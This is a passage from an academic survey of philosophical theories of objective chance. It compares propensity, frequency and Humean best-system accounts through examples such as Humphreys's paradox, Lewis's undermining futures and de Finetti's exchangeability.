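Suárez's main criticism concerns conditional probabilities. Gillies treats every objective probability as conditional on repeatable conditions S, so that P(A) is short for P(A | S), and P(A | B) for P(A | B and S). Suárez uses his own travel as a test. His figures fit a ten-year record in which he flies to North America in nine of the ten springs, and in 16 of the 40 seasons altogether. The probability that he flies, given that it is spring, is 0.9. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is spring, given that he flies, is

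0.9 × 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.5625

The 0.9 looks like Suárez's propensity to travel in spring, but the 0.5625 can't be a propensity of his flights to bring about spring, so he concludes that not every objective probability is a propensity. He doesn't think Gillies could solve this problem by counting a probability as a propensity only if it depends on the repeatable conditions alone. Suárez flies at other times of year too, so spring isn't one of the conditions that produce his flights, and the rule would also exclude the 0.9.

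Gillies has a good reply. In *Causality, propensity, and bayesian networks*, he argues that propensities in his sense are not causes, so they need not point from cause to effect. The 0.5625 could then mean that if Suárez went on travelling under the same conditions, about 56% of the seasons in which he flew would be springs. The conditions can be disposed to produce this frequency without any flight causing a spring. But such a propensity is no longer much like a tendency of one thing to bring about another, which is how Popper introduced the idea.

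Suárez also argues that Gillies must count the repeatable conditions among the events that have probabilities, partly because experimenters couldn't otherwise test the theory. We could then ask for the probability that someone threw a die, given that it shows a six, and no propensity seems to correspond to that. But to test a claim about a die, experimenters need to know only that they threw it, not how probable it was that they would, so Gillies could exclude the conditions from those events.

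### Frequencies under specified conditions

If a propensity is neither a cause nor a property of a single trial, frequencies may be enough. Vervoort argues for this with a modified version of von Mises's theory. In this version, the outcomes of an experiment have probabilities only if someone can repeat the experiment under the same conditions and the share of each outcome settles within a margin δ of a constant as the number of repetitions grows. Each probability is the outcome's share in a series long enough for that margin, so the theory doesn't need an infinite sequence. The margin is typically of the order of 1/√n for n trials, so 10,000 throws of a die give a precision of about 0.01.

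Vervoort divides the conditions into the object, whatever starts the trial and whatever records the result. For a die, these are the die, the throwing hand and the table. Changing any of them can change the probability. Suppose a camera films each throw a microsecond before the die stops, and we count only the throws in which the die already shows a six. The frequency of sixes is then 1 instead of 1/6. Vervoort considers this a different experiment, so the two probabilities don't conflict.

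The conditions that produce stable frequencies can be hard to find. Physicists have made oil droplets bounce across a vibrating film of oil and measured the probability that a droplet passes through a given region. Vervoort explains that a tiny change in the vibration, the droplet's size or the movement of the air can change the probabilities or prevent stable frequencies.

Vervoort thinks propensities add little once a frequentist has specified the conditions. Popper wanted to use them for single quantum events, but Vervoort sees no relevant difference between this atom decaying in the next hour and this die landing on six. He argues that in both cases the probability has empirical meaning only for repeated trials. A believer in single-case propensities could agree that atoms and dice are alike in this respect but conclude that both have single-case chances.

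Vervoort counts conditions as similar enough if a stable distribution of results emerges from them. This test is rather permissive. If someone alternates between a fair die and Popper's loaded die, the frequency of sixes settles at 5/24, halfway between the fair die's 1/6 and the loaded die's 1/4. Vervoort can say that alternating the dice is one repeatable experiment and throwing the fair die alone is another. But the frequency in the mixed series is stable too, so the reason for separating the throws of the two dice has to be that the dice are physically different.

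Rosenthal's die is also a problem for this theory. Vervoort treats the settling of frequencies as a very well-confirmed fact of nature, and expects experimenters to look for a changed condition whenever the frequencies in a series fail to settle as predicted. That is sensible, but with independent throws this can happen even when no condition has changed.

Vervoort's account also needs more than frequencies. He allows an unperformed experiment to have probabilities, provided that someone could perform it or test them indirectly, and he holds that probabilities govern the molecules in a gas even when nobody observes them. He accepts that some people may prefer to call this objective feature a propensity. If nobody has thrown a particular die, something must still make it true that the frequency of sixes would settle near 1/6 and not near 1/4. The natural candidate is the physical character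 of the die and of the way people would throw it, and Hacking and Gillies locate the propensity there.

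## Propensities as the source of chances, not chances themselves

Giere and Gillies disagree about whether propensities belong to single trials or to repeatable conditions, but they agree that a propensity is a probability. They therefore have to reject the conclusion that chance is not propensity, which the argument against propensities draws. Other philosophers accept this conclusion but still hold that propensities exist. On their view, a propensity is a property of a thing or a set-up, and it gives rise to chances but is not itself a chance. Chances might then depend on a class of trials even if propensities don't.

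### Mellor's dispositions

Mellor (1971), in *The Matter of Chance*, treats chances as properties of events, such as the toss of a coin, and propensities as properties of objects, such as the coin's bias. Glynn (2011), in *Review of D. H. Mellor, The Matter of Chance*, explains that Mellor thought a disposition always shows itself in the right circumstances, so a glass that doesn't break when dropped on a hard floor wasn't fragile at that moment. But a fair coin lands heads on only some tosses, so if landing heads were the display of its propensity, the coin would fail to display it half the time. Mellor concluded that the coin displays a whole distribution on every toss, 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails, whichever side comes up.

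A propensity of this kind has no numerical strength. The coin has a bias (a symmetrical one, if the coin is fair), and the numbers belong to the distribution. Popper had spoken instead of a tendency that produces heads about half the time. Salmon (1979) says in *Propensities* that Mellor thought such a tendency needs explaining at least as much as chance does. Explaining it by chance would be circular, and explaining it by how often it succeeds would go back to frequencies.

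Glynn sees no good reason to believe that dispositions never fail, and suspects that Mellor merely stipulated this. He also points out that a dropped fragile glass has its own chance distribution, with a chance of breaking of, say, 1. The coin's chance of 1/2 corresponds to the glass's chance of 1, not to the breaking itself. So even if fragility explains why glasses break, it doesn't follow that a bias explains a coin's chances in the same way.

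Mellor thought that we can sometimes work out a chance distribution without running any trials. He relied on a principle he called connectivity, that two physical systems can't differ in only one property. Coins that differ in bias, for instance, must also differ in something like their centre of gravity. Suppose a coin is symmetrical in every respect connected with bias, and we chalk an H on its tails side and a T on its heads side. The tails side now has every relevant property that the heads side had before, so it must have the same chance of landing upwards. Heads and tails therefore have equal chances, and if the coin can't land on its edge, each chance is 1/2.

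This argument is neat, but it assumes that chalk is irrelevant to a coin's bias and that the centre of gravity is relevant, which people presumably learned by tossing other coins. Glynn adds that the argument doesn't need propensities. It works for anyone who believes that a coin's chances can't change unless something else about the coin changes, and some people who tie chances to frequencies believe that too.

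### A distribution on a single toss

When someone tosses a coin, we see heads or tails, not a distribution. Salmon allows that Mellor can reply that many dispositions have displays nobody can observe directly. A man may be disposed to become unconsciously angry with people who look like his father, and an atom in a crystal is disposed to vibrate more widely when the crystal gets hotter. But wider vibrations have further effects, such as making the crystal expand, whereas a toss that displays 1/2 and 1/2 may be followed by exactly the same events as one that displays 3/4 and 1/4. Salmon therefore thinks Mellor still has to say what it means, physically, for one toss to display a distribution.

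Mellor explains it through belief. The chance of heads is the degree to which it is reasonable to believe that the coin will land heads, and the coin's bias is what makes that degree reasonable. He supports this with an argument about betting. Suppose a gambler has to name a betting quotient r, the share of the total stakes that whoever bets on heads must put up. Her opponent then chooses the size of the stakes and which side she takes. If they repeat the bet N times, with total stakes S each time, and the frequency of heads is f, someone who bets on heads gains

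N × S × (f − r)

By the law of large numbers, f will very probably be close to the chance p if N is large and the tosses are independent. The average gain or loss will then very probably be close to zero if and only if r equals p. So, Mellor argues, p is the reasonable degree of belief.

Salmon objects that "breaking even" here means only having a small average loss. A man who bets one mark on each of 100,000 fair tosses and wins 49,500 of them loses only a pfennig per toss on average, but 1,000 marks in total. The total tends to move further from zero as play continues, with a standard deviation of about 316 marks after 100,000 fair tosses and 3,162 after ten million. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because other quotients are worse. With the same total stakes, a gambler who named a quotient of 0.51 could expect to lose 2,000 marks over 100,000 tosses to an opponent who made her bet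 on heads.

The words "very probably" raise a further problem, because Mellor can't treat this second probability as another chance when he is using it to explain what chances are. He says instead that a very high degree of belief eventually amounts to full belief. Salmon replies that this helps only if the high probability is already a reasonable degree of belief, which Mellor hasn't shown.

The argument depends on the frequency of heads over many tosses, not on the chance of heads on one particular toss. Salmon concludes that the "cash value" of Mellor's theory is very close to that of the frequency theory. Glynn similarly doubts that the gambler can expect to break even unless frequencies make the law about the coin's chances true.

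### The first toss of a biased coin

Laplace considered an untossed coin that we know to be biased, though not in which direction. In Salmon's more detailed version, one machine stamps out blank discs that each land with a certain side up in 3/4 of tosses. A second machine embosses heads on the favoured side of half the discs, chosen at random, and on the other side of the rest. Someone picks a finished coin and tosses it for the first time. What is the chance of heads?

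Mellor finds two propensities here. The coin's bias displays a chance of heads of either 1/4 or 3/4, and the embossing machine displays a chance of 1/2. He says the reasonable degree of belief depends on "what counts as repeating the bet". It is 1/4 or 3/4 if the gambler will keep tossing the same coin, and 1/2 if she will toss a new coin each time. Salmon can't see how this differs from saying that the toss belongs to two possible sequences with different frequencies of heads. The chance was supposed to belong to this toss alone, but it now depends on what kind of trial the toss is.

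A better answer is that the machine has finished its work by the time of the toss, so the chance of heads depends only on the coin's bias. By Lewis's rule for uncertain chances, a person who doesn't know the direction of the bias should still believe in heads to degree 1/2. But this answer takes the chance as given before settling what it is reasonable to believe, and Mellor wanted to explain chance through reasonable belief.

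Salmon wants to keep propensities but distinguish them from probabilities. He would use "propensity" for the strength of a causal tendency and "probability" for frequencies. For example, a golf ball flying towards a house has a tendency to shatter glass, which takes effect only if there is a window in its path. He also suggests that the propensities in quantum theory might be the amplitudes. An amplitude isn't a probability, but physicists get a probability by squaring its magnitude.

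### Humphreys's paradox

Salmon distinguishes propensities from probabilities partly because some probabilities are of a cause given its effect, like the probability that it is spring given that Suárez flies. His own example is the probability that a light bulb that burned out early was made in the newer of a company's two factories. This is hardly a propensity of the bulb to have been made there.

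Salmon credits the point about such inverse probabilities to Paul Humphreys, who published a formal argument in 1985. Suárez (2017), in *The Chances of Propensities*, describes the experiment it uses, in which a source emits photons towards a half-silvered mirror with a screen beyond it. Suppose a photon has a chance of 0.6 of reaching the mirror and, if it does, a chance of 0.5 of passing through to the screen, which it can't reach in any other way. Its chance of arriving at the screen is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Bayes's theorem then gives

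P(mirror | screen) = P(screen | mirror) × P(mirror) / P(screen) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1

As an inference, P(mirror | screen) = 1 is right, because a photon found at the screen must have come through the mirror. But suppose these probabilities are all propensities. The photon arrives at the screen after it meets the mirror, so its arrival can't affect its earlier propensity to reach the mirror. Humphreys states as a principle that this propensity is the same whether or not the photon later arrives. P(mirror | screen) should then be 0.6, which contradicts the value of 1. For photons that don't arrive, Bayes's theorem gives 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which isn't 0.6 either.

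Gillies can reject Humphreys's principle, because his propensities needn't run from cause to effect, and all the photons at the screen have in fact been through the mirror. One could instead say that propensities don't obey the standard axioms of probability, but Suárez reports that the only respectable alternative axioms face similar objections. The remaining option is to give up the idea that all these probabilities are propensities.

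This doesn't yet show that *no* propensity is a probability. A follower of Giere could say that the 0.6 and the 0.5 are propensities, since they concern later events given earlier conditions, and that the 1 is only a result of arithmetic. Suárez rejects the identification of propensities with probabilities altogether, as he did in *Propensities and pragmatism* (2013), which goes back to Peirce. He argues against writing a coin's propensity as a conditional probability, P(heads | fair), because the coin's fairness would then need a probability too, much as the repeatable conditions did in his argument against Gillies.

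An ordinary "if" sentence is also inadequate, because in the logician's basic sense of "if", it is true whenever its first half is false. "If this coin is fair, its chance of heads is 0.9" would then be true of a loaded coin.

Suárez instead attaches the propensity to the probability function as an index. If a is the coin's fairness, then Pₐ(heads) = 1/2, and fairness itself has no probability under Pₐ. We can treat the photons the same way. If s is the propensity of the source, then Pₛ(mirror) = 0.6 and Pₛ(mirror | screen) = 1. Both probabilities are features of the distribution that the source produces, not propensities, so it no longer matters that the second conditions an earlier event on a later one.

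### A radium atom at three levels

Suárez treats propensities, single-case chances and frequencies as three different things. On his view, propensities explain chances, statistical models represent the chances as probabilities, and experimenters test the models against frequencies.

For as long as it exists, the atom has a propensity to decay. Suárez doesn't assume that anything more basic, such as the structure of the nucleus, underlies this propensity. He also leaves open whether propensities in general belong to objects or to whole set-ups.

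The atom's chances of decaying depend on the period we ask about. The chance that it will decay within t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life. With a half-life of 1,602 years, λ is about 0.000433 per year. The atom's chance of decaying is then about 0.04% for the next year, 35% for the next thousand years and 50% for the next 1,602. If one unchanging propensity lies behind all of these chances, it can't be identical with any one of them. Nor is λ a probability. For radon-222, which has a half-life of less than four days, λ is about 66 per year, and no probability is greater than 1. Giere could say that the atom has a separate propensity for each period, but a single property that accounts for all the chances seems simpler.

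The atom will either decay in the coming year or not, so it provides no useful frequency. To test the figure of 0.04%, physicists could watch a million radium atoms for a year. They would have to assume that every atom has the same chance of decaying and that the atoms decay independently. They would then expect about 433 decays, with a probability of about 95% that the number will be between 392 and 473. A count of 600 would be a reason to reject either the 0.04% figure or one of the two assumptions. Salmon notes that independence holds for spontaneous decay but not for induced fission in uranium-235, where one nucleus can set off another.

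If this were the only radium atom in the universe, nobody could carry out the test, but the atom would still have its propensity and its chances. Suárez says little about how chances relate to frequencies. He also declines to give a theory of what chances are, so Hoefer's question of what a primitive chance of 0.4 amounts to still applies to the middle level.

He does say that having a chance *consists in* having a propensity, rather than being caused by it. For example, a coin's having a 1/2 chance of heads consists in its being fair. The idea comes from the philosopher Kit Fine, whose example is that Britain and Germany's being at war in 1940 consisted in what various individuals were doing. Those activities explain the fact that there was a war but didn't cause it.

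We can describe what people did in the war without mentioning the war, and then see why their actions amounted to one. This is harder with radium if we can identify its propensity only as whatever gives the atom those chances of decaying. Explaining the chances by the propensity would then be like saying that a drug sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Glynn reports that Mellor thought a disposition explains something only if we have other grounds for ascribing it, such as the molecular structure of a fragile glass. A coin's shape and balance provide such grounds, but we might have none for a fundamental quantum propensity.

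### Where the class comes back

Separating propensities from chances answers the argument against propensities as it stands, because a propensity can belong to one coin or atom even if chance depends on a class of trials. But Popper introduced propensities to explain how a single throw can have a chance of its own, so a critic can ask whether the link between the propensity and the chance still depends on a class of trials.

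If the radium atom's chance of decaying consists only in its present propensity, later decays elsewhere make no difference to that chance. This follows from what Suárez says about the link between propensities and chances, not from the separation of the two alone. Someone could agree that a bias belongs to the coin, and add that the number that goes with the bias depends on how such coins land throughout history. Glynn thinks such a view would make propensities redundant, because a law could connect the coin's centre of gravity directly with its chance of heads. Suárez himself quotes a passage from a 2005 book by Mellor in which the chance of decay involves "a hypothetical limiting frequency" among similar atoms, which makes the chance depend on a class again.

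Suárez allows propensities to act together, as when a stronger gravitational field makes a loaded coin even more likely to land heads. But the chances that propensities produce separately don't determine the chances that they produce together. In Humphreys's experiment, the source gives a photon that reaches the mirror a 0.5 chance of arriving at the screen. The mirror also has a propensity that gives the photon a chance of getting through. These two chances must be equal, but the indexed notation doesn't ensure that they are. The two particles in a singlet pair would need a propensity that they have as a pair.

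Separating propensities from chances helps least with the dependence of chance on the kind of trial. Mellor held that propensities entail indeterminism, which Salmon found unacceptable for much the same reasons as Eagle. Suárez can agree with Salmon, since he says we explain the chances of coins by their ordinary properties, not by quantum mechanics. The chance that a given toss lands heads may then be 1/2 relative to the coin's fairness and close to 1 relative to the exact way the coin left the thumb. These chances don't conflict, because they are relative to different things.

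Hájek avoided contradiction in much the same way by making every chance conditional, but the forty-year-old runner can still ask which of his chances to use. Suárez's indexes narrow the choice, because an index has to be a real property that explains the chance, and most of the classes a man belongs to don't correspond to one. But smoking, running and a heart murmur probably all do. With Laplace's coin, we could choose by the order of events, because the embossing machine had finished before anyone tossed the coin, but the runner smokes, runs and has a murmur all at once. A single-case theorist would have to index his chance to all of these properties and any others that make a difference, which together are Fetzer's complete set of relevant conditions.

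## Chances fixed by the overall pattern of events

Mellor and Suárez keep propensities but separate them from chances. Other philosophers give up propensities as a basic feature of the world and accept that chance depends on a class of events. On their view, a radium atom's chance of decaying is like a town's climate. A town can have a dry climate on the day of a storm because its climate depends on its weather over many years. Similarly, an atom can have a 35% chance of decaying within the next thousand years because of how such atoms, and perhaps everything else, behave throughout history.

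### The best summary of history

Lewis wanted to believe that two worlds with exactly the same particular events must also have the same laws, causes and chances, a view philosophers call Humean, after David Hume. In 1980 Lewis couldn't see how chance fitted into this view, but in 1994 he published a single theory of both laws and chances. *The Third Way on Objective Probability* (Hoefer 2007) explains and then revises that theory.

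Lewis considers all the systems of statements that could summarise the history of the world. Whatever a system implies about actual events must be true. A system may also assign numbers to possible outcomes, such as 0.5 to a tritium atom's decaying within 12.32 years. Lewis doesn't require these numbers to be the true chances, because he hasn't yet defined chance. He compares the systems by their simplicity, their strength (how much they cover) and their fit (the probability they give to the actual history). The best system has the best balance of all three. Its general statements are the laws of nature, and the numbers that follow from it are the chances.

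Suppose the history of a small world consists of 10,000 coin tosses, 5,017 of them heads, in no discernible order. A list of all the results would fit perfectly but would be far too complicated. A system that gives heads a probability of 0.5017 on each toss is much simpler, and one that gives it 1/2 is simpler still. Using 0.5017 makes the actual sequence only about 6% more probable than using 1/2, which does not seem enough to justify the extra digits. The chance of heads is therefore 1/2. If there had been 5,300 heads, the chance would not have been 1/2, because a probability of 0.53 would have made the sequence more than 60 million times as probable.

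Unlike actual frequentism, this theory can give a sensible chance to a single event of a rare kind. Suppose that in all of history physicists measure only one electron at an angle of exactly 37.2° to the axis along which it is certain to give "up". The frequency of "up" at that angle is 0 or 1. But the results at other angles fit the formula cos²(θ/2), and one formula is simpler than a separate number for every angle. So the best system gives this electron a chance of about 0.90.

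The chance applies to one particular measurement but isn't intrinsic to it. A duplicate electron in a duplicate apparatus would have a different chance in a world where the results at other angles followed a different formula.

The theory is less precise than it looks. Ismael says in *On Chance (or, Why I am Only a Half-Humean)* that nobody has given an adequate account of simplicity and strength. Fit is also a problem, because in a world with infinitely many chance events every competing system may give the actual history a probability of zero. Hoefer follows Adam Elga's suggestion to ask instead whether the actual history is typical of those the system describes.

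### The contradiction and the revised rule

Because the best system depends on the whole of history, some futures that have a chance of occurring would have made the present chances different. These are called undermining futures. In the small world, suppose that 1/2 is the best figure whenever the total number of heads is between 4,800 and 5,200. Before the first toss, the chance that the total will fall outside this range is about 1 in 16,000.

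Now consider someone who is certain of the correct theory of chance for this world, and who knows how the theory depends on the total. By the Principal Principle, she should believe to a degree of about 1/16,000 that the total will fall outside the range. But if it did, the theory would be false, so she should give this possibility no credence at all. In symbols, let H be the history so far, T the theory of chance and F an undermining future. The principle requires

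C(F | H and T) = ch(F) > 0

but H and F together imply that T is false, so C(F | H and T) = 0.

Lewis had already seen this difficulty in 1980. He considered avoiding it by supposing that chances depend on past events in the same way in every possible world, so that no future could make the theory of chance false. But then any two perfectly reasonable people who knew the whole of history so far would have to agree on how strongly to believe everything else, and he found it hard to believe that being reasonable requires so much agreement.

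In 1994 Lewis instead adopted a revised rule, which Ned Hall had proposed:

C(A | H and T) = ch(A | T)

Someone who knows the theory of chance, T, should match her belief in A to the chance of A *given that T is true*, which is ch(A and T)/ch(T). This conditional chance is zero for an undermining future, so the contradiction disappears. In most other cases, conditioning on T makes only a tiny difference. The probability of heads on the first toss is still 1/2, and the probability of exactly 5,000 heads rises by about 0.006 per cent.

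The two rules can also differ a great deal. Suppose 9,999 of the tosses have taken place and 5,200 were heads. The chance of heads on the last toss is still 1/2, but another head would take the total out of the range. By the revised rule, a person who knows the theory should be certain of tails. This makes sense if the theory is partly information about the future, a little like the report of a witness who has already seen the toss. But it means that people should not always match their degree of belief to the known chance, even when nobody has told them about later events. Lewis had thought that his original principle captured everything we know about chance. He now had to say that nothing fits it perfectly, but that the chances of the best system fit it well enough to deserve the name.

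The revised rule also does not eliminate undermining. In the small world, the theory of chance still has a chance slightly below 1 of being true. Kment points out that Lewis called undermining "peculiar" and thought his original principle more intuitive than the new one. Believers in brute propensities can accept the revised rule without difficulty, because if the theory of chance doesn't depend on future events, it has a chance of 1 and the two rules agree.

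Philosophers still disagree about whether the repair works, or whether it was necessary. Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, argues that Lewis misdiagnosed the problem and didn't solve it. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, argues that even the original principle might not contradict Lewis's Humean view. Denying that chances are real may not avoid the problem either, since Briggs (2009), in *The big bad bug bites anti-realists about chance*, finds that anti-realists face much the same one.

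### Patterns that people can use

Hoefer keeps the idea of a best system but separates chances from laws. On Lewis's theory, if the best system for our world contained only deterministic laws, there might be no chances between 0 and 1 anywhere, even in casinos, which Hoefer considers disastrous. Hoefer proposes a separate best system of chances, one that is best for creatures with our abilities and needs. It can cover coins, trains and diseases as well as particles. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, stays closer to Lewis but agrees that chances between 0 and 1 can exist under deterministic laws.

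He compares the patterns behind chances to the pattern of black and white grains in a photograph of a grey wall. If 40% of the grains are white, a patch of 12 grains may contain eight white ones or only two, but every large patch will be close to 40% white. The wall in the photograph really is grey, although none of the grains is, and we don't have to suppose that each grain had a tendency to be white.

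Hoefer doesn't count every frequency as a chance. If the arrival times of the 9:37 train vary irregularly around a stable average, the frequency with which it is on time counts as a chance. If the train is instead nearly always late on Fridays and punctual on Mondays, and its record also changes unpredictably over the years, that frequency is probably not a chance.

For Hoefer, a chance always belongs to a kind of set-up, so it depends on the kind of trial as well as on the pattern of results. Provided the death rates are stable, he can accept 1%, 2.5% and 0.8% as the objective chances of death for men of forty, smokers of forty, and smokers of forty who run. Someone who knows only that a man is forty can reasonably use the 1%. Once she learns that he smokes and runs, and learns the death rate for such men, this information is inadmissible with respect to the 1%, and she should use the 0.8%.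 Hoefer doubts that each person also has an individual chance of falling ill, and thinks we could never discover such a chance if it existed.

When a mechanism produces the pattern, we can sometimes work out the chance without counting results. In a model by the statistician Persi Diaconis, a tossed coin obeys Newton's laws, and its initial upward speed and rate of spin determine how it lands. On a graph of these two quantities, the values that lead to heads and those that lead to tails form narrow alternating bands. If the values for actual tosses are scattered without regard to the bands, about half of the coins will land heads. Similar reasoning gives each slot of a 43-slot roulette wheel a chance of 1/43, even if nobody ever builds one.

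### Why believe to the degree of the pattern?

Hoefer's main argument for his theory is that it explains why chances should guide belief, which he thinks propensity theories can't do. Suppose people throw fair dice ten million times in all of history, and the sixes make up 1/6 of the results and are scattered irregularly, as in a typical record of independent throws. If we divide the record into 10,000 blocks of 1,000 throws, a guess that 1/6 of a block will be sixes is closer to the truth than a guess of 1/4 in all but a handful of the blocks. With blocks of 100 throws, the guess of 1/6 is closer in about 85% of them.

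Because these percentages are shares of the events in an actual record, Hoefer doesn't have to assume that a high chance of something is a reason to expect it. People who try to justify the Principal Principle by the law of large numbers make that assumption.

Hoefer argues that someone who will throw a die only once should also believe to degree 1/6 that it will land six, because using this figure for 1,000 throws means using it for each throw, and a series of unreasonable beliefs can't add up to a reasonable policy. This step seems less secure. The argument shows that the policy works well in most parts of the record, but the thrower has to assume that her own throw isn't special. An actual frequentist has to make the same assumption to derive a degree of belief for one silver atom from the total. The assumption is modest, though, and a believer in brute propensities needs a stronger one.

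The argument is also weaker for rare set-ups. Suppose people spin a 43-slot wheel only 800 times in all of history, and the double zero comes up 32 times, a frequency of 1/25. Hoefer would still give it a chance of 1/43, because of the wheel's symmetry and the behaviour of other wheels. But 1/43 may not be a better guess than 1/25 for most runs of 50 spins. Hoefer admits that an actual frequentist has a slight advantage here.

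He deals with undermining by limiting how chances should be used. His argument concerns guesses about fairly small parts of history, so he thinks people shouldn't use chances to set their beliefs about parts large enough to change the chances themselves. The advice is reasonable, and nobody will ever need to break it, but it amounts to accepting that the Principal Principle has exceptions.

Hoefer stays very close to frequentism in one respect. Suppose the laws of microphysics, applied to the exact state of the world at six each morning, usually give the 9:37 train a chance of about 0.3 of being late, but over its whole history it is late on only 15% of mornings. Hoefer argues that 0.15 may be the better guide, since the chances for particles only have to match the pattern of events among particles. A propensity theorist would attribute the low rate of lateness to luck.

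### General probabilities first

Ismael also rejects basic propensities, but she doesn't identify chances with patterns. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* starts from general probabilities and uses them to define the single-case chance of an event e at time t:

chₜ(e) = Pr(e | the history of the world before t)

In Lewis's labyrinth, the visitor's chance at 11:30 of reaching the centre by noon is the general probability of reaching it by then, given everything that has happened up to 11:30. Once the visitor arrives, the arrival is part of the history, so the chance is 1 from then on. On this definition, a single event can have a chance only because a general probability covers events of that kind.

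Ismael explains why chance should guide belief by comparing it with invented rivals. "Pance" is the probability of an event given the history of Australia before 2001, and "trance" is its probability given the whole of history, including the future. Anyone who followed pance would sometimes doubt things she knew had already happened. Trance would never mislead anyone, but nobody can find out what it is. Chance is the probability of an event given everything someone could in principle know at the time, and nothing later.

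In *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, Ismael treats general probabilities as a basic part of a physical theory, alongside its laws. Scientists test the whole theory by checking how well it predicts what they observe. Philosophers can accept this and still disagree about whether general probabilities are patterns, propensities or something else.

In *On Chance*, Ismael calls herself a "half-Humean". She agrees with Humeans that there is nothing behind the stable frequencies, but denies that a statement about chance is a disguised description of them. She thinks it is more like a hedged prediction, which we base on the frequencies we know about. For example, a gambler might notice that a roulette wheel has given a stable proportion of reds, then discover that the croupier controls it with a lever under the table. The gambler can accept that the pattern exists but refuse to bet that it will continue.

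Ismael also argues that a best system allows for worlds that it wouldn't describe best. Suppose a world contains a very long series of tosses, about half of them heads, and the best system gives heads a chance of 1/2. According to that system, the tosses could all have landed heads. But the best summary of an all-heads world would give heads a chance of 1. Loewer replies that our laws may allow such a world without being the laws of that world. Ismael doesn't think this helps, because anyone who accepts the system still accepts claims about what is possible, and no description of actual events contains those claims.

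If this is right, the contradiction over undermining doesn't arise in its original form. An undermining future would make a statement about chance look like a bad guess, but wouldn't logically contradict it. But it is hard to say what would make such a guess correct. Two people who agreed about every event, past and future, could still disagree about whether a coin's chance of heads was 0.5 or 0.51. Giere would say that one of them might be right about the coin's propensity. Ismael can say that one figure is a better guide for people who don't know the future, but it is unclear what further fact the two people could be disagreeing about.

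### Can a pattern explain itself?

Believers in propensities object that pattern-based theories reverse the order of explanation. If each silver atom has a strong propensity to go up, that seems to explain why most of them do. But if the chance is only part of a summary of what silver atoms do, using it to explain the pattern is close to saying that most of them go up because most of them go up.

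One can raise this objection without assuming indeterminism. In *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, Emery argues that chances are the probabilities that explain frequencies, and that they can exist in a deterministic world. Her example is an ice cube in a glass of lukewarm water. In a world with classical laws, the exact state of the molecules determines whether the ice will melt, and in a few possible states it would grow while the water around it began to boil. Relative to the facts about temperature, pressure and volume, the ice can still have a very high probability of melting. On Emery's account, this probability counts as a chance if it explains why ice melts in trial after trial.

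The explanation is less circular when a pattern explains only a small part of itself. One afternoon's results with silver atoms are a tiny part of the world's history, so it isn't trivial to explain them by showing that they fit a much wider pattern. For coins, Hoefer can also appeal to the mechanics of tossing, which, together with the scattered starting conditions, explain why about half of 1,000 tosses land heads. But he has no explanation in terms of chance for why the starting conditions are scattered in that way. He grants that chances of his kind don't explain events in the deepest sense, because the chances are a product of those events.

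Ismael replies that explanations have to stop somewhere. She quotes the philosopher David Albert, who says the world as a whole is "merely, purely, there" and isn't the sort of thing anyone could explain. On this view, anyone who demands something behind the pattern is simply assuming that Humeans are wrong. Ismael and Hoefer doubt that propensities would explain much anyway, and Hoefer, too, compares them to a drug's sleep-inducing power.

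The propensity theorist seems to have a slightly stronger case in this exchange. A shared propensity of 0.89 would be a single fact that explains thousands of separate results, whereas for a Humean the results just happen to agree. But the propensity explains them only with the help of the Principal Principle, which propensity theorists have to assume.

Propensity theorists also ask why anyone should expect a pattern to continue if nothing is keeping it going. This is a serious question, but positing a propensity doesn't obviously answer it, because someone who believes that silver atoms have had a propensity of 0.89 until now still has to assume that they will have it tomorrow.

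### Distant atoms

The other complaint is that whether this atom decays seems to have nothing to do with atoms in distant galaxies. That intuition fits the ordinary concept of chance that Lewis described in 1980, but on his later theory, this atom would have had a different chance of decaying if radium elsewhere had behaved differently.

Humeans can reply that distant atoms help to determine what the chance is without influencing the decay. The chance also depends less on those atoms than it would under actual frequentism. If one more distant atom had decayed, the frequency would have been slightly different, but the best system would still have contained the same round number or formula. Only a very large change in the pattern would alter the chance. Hoefer says that we must simply accept whatever dependence remains.

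It is hard to be fully comfortable with this view. Suppose a universe contains only a single radium atom, which decays after 900 years. A system that just stated when the atom decayed would be simple and complete, so the best system would include no chances. A propensity theorist can say that the atom had about a 32% chance of decaying by that time, the same as it would have had in our universe. Many people will find this obviously right. A Humean can answer that our confidence in the 32% comes from a universe with plenty of radium, and that we have no idea what to expect of an atom in an otherwise empty one.

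### Chance as a symmetry in belief

Lewis and Hoefer place the class of events in the world, but Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who thought that all probabilities are degrees of belief, placed it in people's judgements. In *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (2025), Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni defend his approach as the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed it. They ask what role chance plays in our reasoning, and whether we could reason in the same way without believing that chance exists.

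A person's beliefs about a series of trials are exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to her. She may think successes more likely than failures, but she finds "success, failure, success" exactly as probable as "failure, success, success". De Finetti proved that exchangeable beliefs about an endless series always have a certain form. The probability of any particular sequence with k successes and n − k failures is

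∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

where μ is a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Someone would have the same beliefs if she thought that the trials were independent, with a fixed but unknown chance p, and spread her credence over the possible values of p according to μ. She can therefore reason as if there were an unknown chance without believing that there is one.

Dawid's urn starts with one red ball and one green ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. The probability of red, red, green is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of green, red, red is the same, 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Someone who knows how the urn works gives every sequence of draws the same probability as someone who thinks that each draw has the same unknown chance of red, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. But the chance of red actually changes from draw to draw, because the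 contents of the urn change.

Exchangeability, unlike independence, allows people to learn from past results. If a doctor regarded her patients' results as independent, with a success rate she already knew, 100 recoveries in a row would not change her degree of belief that the next patient will recover. Suppose instead that she starts with the same beliefs as in the urn case and sees a drug work for 60 of 100 patients. Her degree of belief that it will work for the next patient is then 61/102, or just under 60%. On de Finetti's view, she expresses this degree of belief when she says that the drug has a 60% chance of success, and she doesn't have to think of the 60% as a physical property of the drug.

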